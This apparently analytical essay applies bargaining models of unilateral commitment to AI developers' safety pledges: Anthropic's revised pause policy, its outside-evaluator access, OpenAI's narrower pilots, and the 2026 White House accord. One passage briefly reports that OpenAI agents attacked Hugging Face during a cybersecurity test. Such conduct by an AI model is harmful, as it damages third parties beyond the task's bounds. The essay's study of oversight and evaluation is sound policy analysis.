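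Legal uncertainty can stop talks before anyone makes an offer. An article in Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. If the developers cannot talk, the chance of agreement is already zero, so A's commitment cannot reduce it. The commitment adds a contribution that nobody would otherwise have made, which raises the total surplus by 10 − cA, although A still loses cA.

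### Who makes the offer, and to how many?

Konrad and Thum's result requires the committed developer to have the right to set the terms, and nothing in the AI industry gives it that right. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, the provider and each firm take turns making proposals. In the running example, the effect disappears if each developer is equally likely to make the offer, and reverses if B always makes it.

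A government or an industry body might instead propose that both developers contribute and neither pay the other. The effect would then be as strong as when side payments are impossible.

With three developers, the effect can disappear. Suppose each contribution is worth 10 to all three, and the deal goes ahead only if everyone accepts. An uncommitted A can ask B and C for 10 each, and both will always accept, since each still ends up with 10 − c. If A has committed, B and C already have A's contribution, but each still wants the other's. A then proposes the deal with no side payments, which everyone again accepts, because asking for better terms would risk losing two contributions worth 20 to A.

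This result depends on a single refusal being enough to stop the whole deal. If the others would go ahead anyway, each developer would have a reason to stay out and benefit from their work. Adding laboratories can also increase what each one loses by holding back. In Gan's scenario, each laboratory puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two laboratories, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four.

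### Promises that a developer can withdraw

In Konrad and Thum's model, A cannot back out of its commitment, but a company may be able to withdraw a voluntary promise. Suppose both developers know that A has a 50% chance of abandoning its contribution if the talks fail. The average chance of agreement is then 62.5%, halfway between the figures with and without a binding commitment. The weaker promise does less harm because B has less to gain by refusing and waiting for A to contribute.

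A developer that has fallen behind may be especially tempted to withdraw. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants act as competing companies for an average of ten rounds. They could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most development steps by the end won. Falling behind led participants to develop unsafely. The game is far simpler than a real company's decision, but it suggests that a promise to go slowly may be hardest to keep when a rival does not follow.

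Developers might not keep the joint agreement either. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all the laboratories to slow down would fail because each would gain by speeding up again. If developers worry more about whether a partner will keep its word than about what the partner's safety work costs, early safety work could make agreement more likely, as North's early cuts did in Jakob and Lessmann's model.

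## What happened when AI developers committed first?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has twice made a major safety promise before its rivals did. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it replaced this with a promise that depends on its competitors. In September 2026 it promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. OpenAI said the same day that it would do the same, and 17 days later six companies signed a joint accord at the White House.

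### The promise to pause

Anthropic made the first promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

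The promise depended on what Anthropic's models could do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) confirms that the earlier commitment applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In that sense it was unilateral, though Anthropic could rewrite it.

People disagree about how firmly Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* presents the policy as a way to establish practices that regulators could later require, which would work even if the commitments were not strictly binding. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast.

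A conditional promise burdens a developer only if the condition is met. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that no developer had yet paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, so it had apparently never borne the main burden of its promise. It did have to introduce stricter protections in 2025, when evaluators found that a new model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

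The condition also depended on Anthropic's own judgement of its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), this gave the company a perverse incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger costly measures or even a pause.

Other leading developers followed with their own policies. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said that more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans and that its own policy had been the first of its kind. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's example influenced the others, but the companies made these commitments ahead of a summit of governments, and the governments may have wanted visible promises regardless of Anthropic's example. The companies wrote separate plans, which did not amount to a joint agreement to pause.

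### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic said it made the change in version 3.0 in response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that the company had similarly conceded that a pause by one laboratory would mostly give the lead to those that continued.

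Konrad and Thum argue that a promise weakens A's position in later talks, but Anthropic was concerned about what would happen without any talks. It doubted that a unilateral pause would make the world safer at all, whereas in the running example A's contribution is worth 10 to B even if B does nothing.

The new policy replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on the competition:

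- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary.
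- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

The first is still a unilateral promise, and it applies only when a delay would cost Anthropic relatively little. The second comes closest to a conditional commitment, but no single competitor can trigger it, which was also the weakness of the European Union's offer of a 30% cut. The third is weakened by private costs, because only Anthropic knows what copying a rival's measure would cost it, and outsiders could hardly challenge a claim that the cost was too high.

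Many outsiders saw the revision as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that some people now considered labs' safety commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If others share that doubt, withdrawing the commitment has made it harder for any developer to show good faith by making a promise.

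Under its new commitments, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in November 2026 that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. Under version 3.0, crossing it would require a delay only if Anthropic were also clearly ahead or had competitors with stronger precautions than its own.

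### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development in three steps (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In the first, each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check whether it follows its own safety practices. The second is coordination between companies in democratic countries, including limits on the rate of progress, and the third is coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

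Evaluators cost far less than a pause and serve a different purpose, since Amodei calls them the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. Using them early could help if developers doubt each other's promises, as the regions do in Jakob and Lessmann's model.

Part of the cost is public. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The risk of leaking trade secrets is harder to quantify. Reuters found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

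Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only that "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

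Anthropic began carrying out its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on terms that differ from Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Pilots at OpenAI |
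|---|---|---|
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Material for particular questions, agreed in advance |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; limited contact with staff |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

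OpenAI and its assessors published most of these terms, and several researchers found them too restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of Altman's promise, partly because none involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

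Anthropic has not given everyone full access either. According to NDTV, its other partnerships are at an early stage, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture has a separate weakness as an evaluator because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

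OpenAI therefore followed Anthropic's example, but apparently only part of the way, as followers did in the leadership experiments.

The limits on pace that Amodei wanted in his second step were not in place by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned to proposals for legislation and said Anthropic had taken further voluntary steps. That same month, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This did not break Anthropic's September commitment, which was to admit evaluators rather than to slow down alone. METR's review also began well before the essay, so it is a poor test of whether the essay changed anything.

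### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the closest thing to a joint agreement. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

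*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Its four layers do not make one company's duties depend on another's. Every signatory accepts the same list of measures and pays for its own, so the accord resembles the deal with no side payment, except that the deal fixes the size of each developer's contribution. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose a thorough outside review or a light one and still claim to have met its commitments.

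Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had committed to controls and audits. Amodei had asked for evaluators with employee-like access and for limits on the pace of development. Zuckerberg mentioned neither in his statement, and neither is among the four layers he was praising. A company can therefore support the accord without accepting the central part of Amodei's plan.

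The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense. Either could lead to firmer obligations. Meanwhile, the accord may have given OpenAI a promise that was easier to keep than Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI said in announcing its pilots that they supported its commitments under the accord, and thezvi observed that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

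### Did Anthropic's example cause the others to follow?

The timing and wording of Altman's pledge favour the explanation that he was following an example, since he responded on the day of the essay and promised the same unusual form of access. Amodei also describes a more gradual mechanism. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, going first helps Anthropic attract talented staff and puts rivals that hold back at a disadvantage. Konrad and Thum's model includes neither effect. However, Amodei has an interest in this account being true, and thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in.

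Public alarm is at least as plausible an explanation. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei gave that incident as one of his two reasons for acting, so it could have led to both his commitment and Altman's even if neither influenced the other. Altman said OpenAI had spent weeks discussing the need to pace development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That weakens the case that the essay put the subject on OpenAI's agenda, though the essay may still explain why OpenAI chose this particular measure.

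Government action fits the later events better. The accord came after both pledges, but it may have helped turn OpenAI's pledge into contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI over its safety record the week OpenAI announced the pilots. The suit cannot have prompted the negotiations, because OpenAI had said in October that it was already finalising contracts, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

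Signalling explains Anthropic's second promise, to let in evaluators, better than its first, to pause. Almost any company could promise a future pause, even one that did not expect to keep its word, because the promise required little until a model crossed a threshold. Letting in evaluators is riskier for a company with something to hide. Once Anthropic had done so, OpenAI might have looked as if it had more to hide if it refused. But Anthropic had other reasons to look responsible. It had filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the listing.

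### Why these cases cannot measure the effect

Nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 without Amodei's commitment. Even with 300 laboratory bargains, Hoffmann and colleagues got an inconclusive result in the setting closest to the model. The AI case is a single sequence of events, in which the companies were also reacting to the same incidents and the same government.

Costs are also mostly hidden. The billion-dollar figure is for five years of planned work and excludes any loss from exposing secrets. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's cost is higher or lower than Anthropic's, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI's narrower terms reflect a higher cost or a wish to do less. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he does not give a total to compare with the gains.

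The most basic difficulty is that a developer may match a pledge for reasons unrelated to it. In the running example, B never contributes without compensation, so if cB is 6, B would match A's promise only if doing so brought it some further benefit worth more than 6, such as relief from public criticism. Suppose that benefit is 8. If it comes from the Hugging Face incident, B would contribute whether or not A had promised anything. If it exists only because A's promise makes B look bad by comparison, A's promise caused B's contribution. An outsider sees both developers contributing in either case.

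Neither case tests Konrad and Thum's prediction about the price A sets for a joint deal and whether B accepts it. Anthropic did not publicly offer to grant access on condition that OpenAI did the same on equal terms, so OpenAI had no public offer to refuse. Such an offer would have forced the two companies to define "employee-like access" before either granted it, and their differences over Slack, staff interviews and publication would have come up while Anthropic could still withhold access.
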